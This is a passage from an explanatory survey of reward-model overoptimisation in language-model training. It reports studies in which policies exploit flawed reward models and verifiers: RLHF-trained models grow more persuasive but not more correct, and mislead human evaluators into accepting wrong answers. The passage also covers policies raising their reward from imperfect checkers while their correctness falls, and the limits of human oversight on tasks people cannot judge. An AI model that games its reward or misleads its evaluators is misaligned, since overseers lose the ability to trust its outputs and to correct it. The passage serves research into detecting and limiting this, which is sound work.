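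This result came from search with a fixed policy, and training the policy could give a different one. The result does agree with Sun and colleagues' finding that weighted voting, which depends less on any single score, beats best-of-n on hard problems.

Confidence scores may not reveal the problem either. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that reward models were well calibrated on responses very unlike their training data but overconfident on slightly unfamiliar ones. A policy in training produces slightly unfamiliar responses before very unfamiliar ones, so it reaches the range where the reward model is overconfident first.

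### When people are the judges

A policy that exploits its reward model would be less worrying if people could easily see that its outputs were bad. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can see this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write programs for APPS problems. For the questions, they used either a general reward model, trained on votes from a public chatbot comparison site, or a specific one, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. A program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people check code.

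The researchers then paid 45 evaluators to judge answers the model gave before and after training. The evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. A false positive is a wrong answer that an evaluator accepted.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluator error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
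| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies became more persuasive, but their correctness barely changed. No one had intended to train them to mislead. Each question had two possible answers, and with the specific reward model, evaluators' accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

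Training on true correctness instead made the policies more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The difference therefore came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself. Labels on easy tasks are consistent with rewarding either approval or correctness, but the two diverged here under optimisation.

People had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and they would catch more mistakes with more time. But a short time limit on a task that people could otherwise do is a reasonable stand-in for a task that is too hard for them. Wen and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models, so their results don't show whether larger ones mislead people more.

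### Fresh judgements during training

A developer can stop from time to time, collect new judgements of what the policy now produces, and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If the developer splits a total distance d into k equal rounds, each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

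Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the final score, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round. The paper did not test this assumption.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested training a policy against a reward model on two tasks that no program can check. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment. A stronger Claude model stood in for the human expert, and each policy's own base model served as the reward model. The table gives the performance gap recovered, where 0% is the policy's score before training and 100% is its score after training directly on the expert's grades. It also shows how many fewer expert judgements each method needed than direct training.

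| Method | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No updates, stopped at the best point | 8% | 39% |
| Expert feedback added to the reward model's prompt | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | Up to 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Reward model fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer; 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

Without updates, the policies began to overoptimise within a few hundred steps. The expert's written comments mattered as well as its grades, because when the reward model was fine-tuned on the grades alone, the policies overoptimised within 200 steps in every round.

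These are good results, but the expert could judge every output it saw and was more capable than the policy. The method gets more out of each expert judgement, which helps when those judgements are expensive. It relies little on transfer from easy to hard tasks, because the expert grades the same tasks that the policy trains on. If no expert can judge the hard outputs, people can only supply fresh labels for easy ones, and the reward model still has to generalise from those to the hard ones. Ye and Benton did not test that case.

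Fresh labels on easy tasks might also become less informative as the policy improves. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studied tasks in which an answer must meet two conditions. On GSM8K, training raised the share of answers in the required format from 42% to 98%. A verifier that checked the format then seemed to get much worse at telling successful answers from failures. Its score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. It could still identify badly formatted answers almost perfectly, but there were very few left to identify.

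Retraining such a verifier on the new answers can damage it, because those answers contain almost no examples of the fault it is meant to catch. In an experiment with electrocardiogram data, such retraining made a verifier worse on outputs from other sources, and keeping old failures in the training data prevented the damage. Similarly, a policy that has mastered every easy task produces few wrong easy answers for people to label.

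*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes an alternative that needs no new judgements. It gives more weight to old labels on answers that most resemble what the policy now writes, but it can't help much if none of the labelled answers resemble the new ones.

### Limiting optimisation

Developers often penalise the policy for diverging from where it started. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not raise the true quality reached at a given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

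Early stopping requires knowing when output quality peaks. On familiar tasks, a developer can find out by having trusted judges check a sample of outputs, but nobody can tell on tasks that people can't evaluate. A limit chosen on easy tasks will be too loose if quality peaks earlier on hard ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the checklist in its context, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy without the checklist. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to satisfy the checklist. With the weaker verifier, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, while the verifier's own scores kept rising. If this also works on hard tasks, developers could use it to decide when to stop training without any labels for those tasks. They tested it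 only on familiar prompts, and it depends on a checklist that describes a good answer.

Developers can also combine several reward models, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recommends, but this doesn't protect against mistakes they all share. All these methods limit the harm from a reward model's errors, but any improvement on hard tasks still has to come from judgements that transferred correctly from easy tasks.

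### Replacing the reward model with a check

Transfer from easy tasks is unnecessary when the hard tasks can be checked automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists formal proof checkers, game results, and observable changes in an environment as ways to do this, besides known answers and software tests. Some methods instead reward a model for being confident or for giving the same answer repeatedly. These methods, like the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used, work on hard tasks only if the model already gets most of them right.

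Most checks are weaker than a proof checker, and policies can exploit them too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a language model with an imperfect automated check and found that the model's reward rose while its correctness fell. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against seven deliberately damaged checkers and scored every output with an exact checker. The damaged checkers' errors, measured without running a model, predicted what kind of result each training run would have.

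Checks on final answers also miss the faulty reasoning that Zheng and colleagues found behind many correct answers to hard problems. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that taking more samples did not remove correct answers with faulty reasoning. A developer can correct for a check's errors by auditing some of the answers it accepts, and in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* such a correction reversed the fall in correctness. But the auditor has to know which accepted answers are wrong, and on the hardest tasks people may again be unable to judge that.
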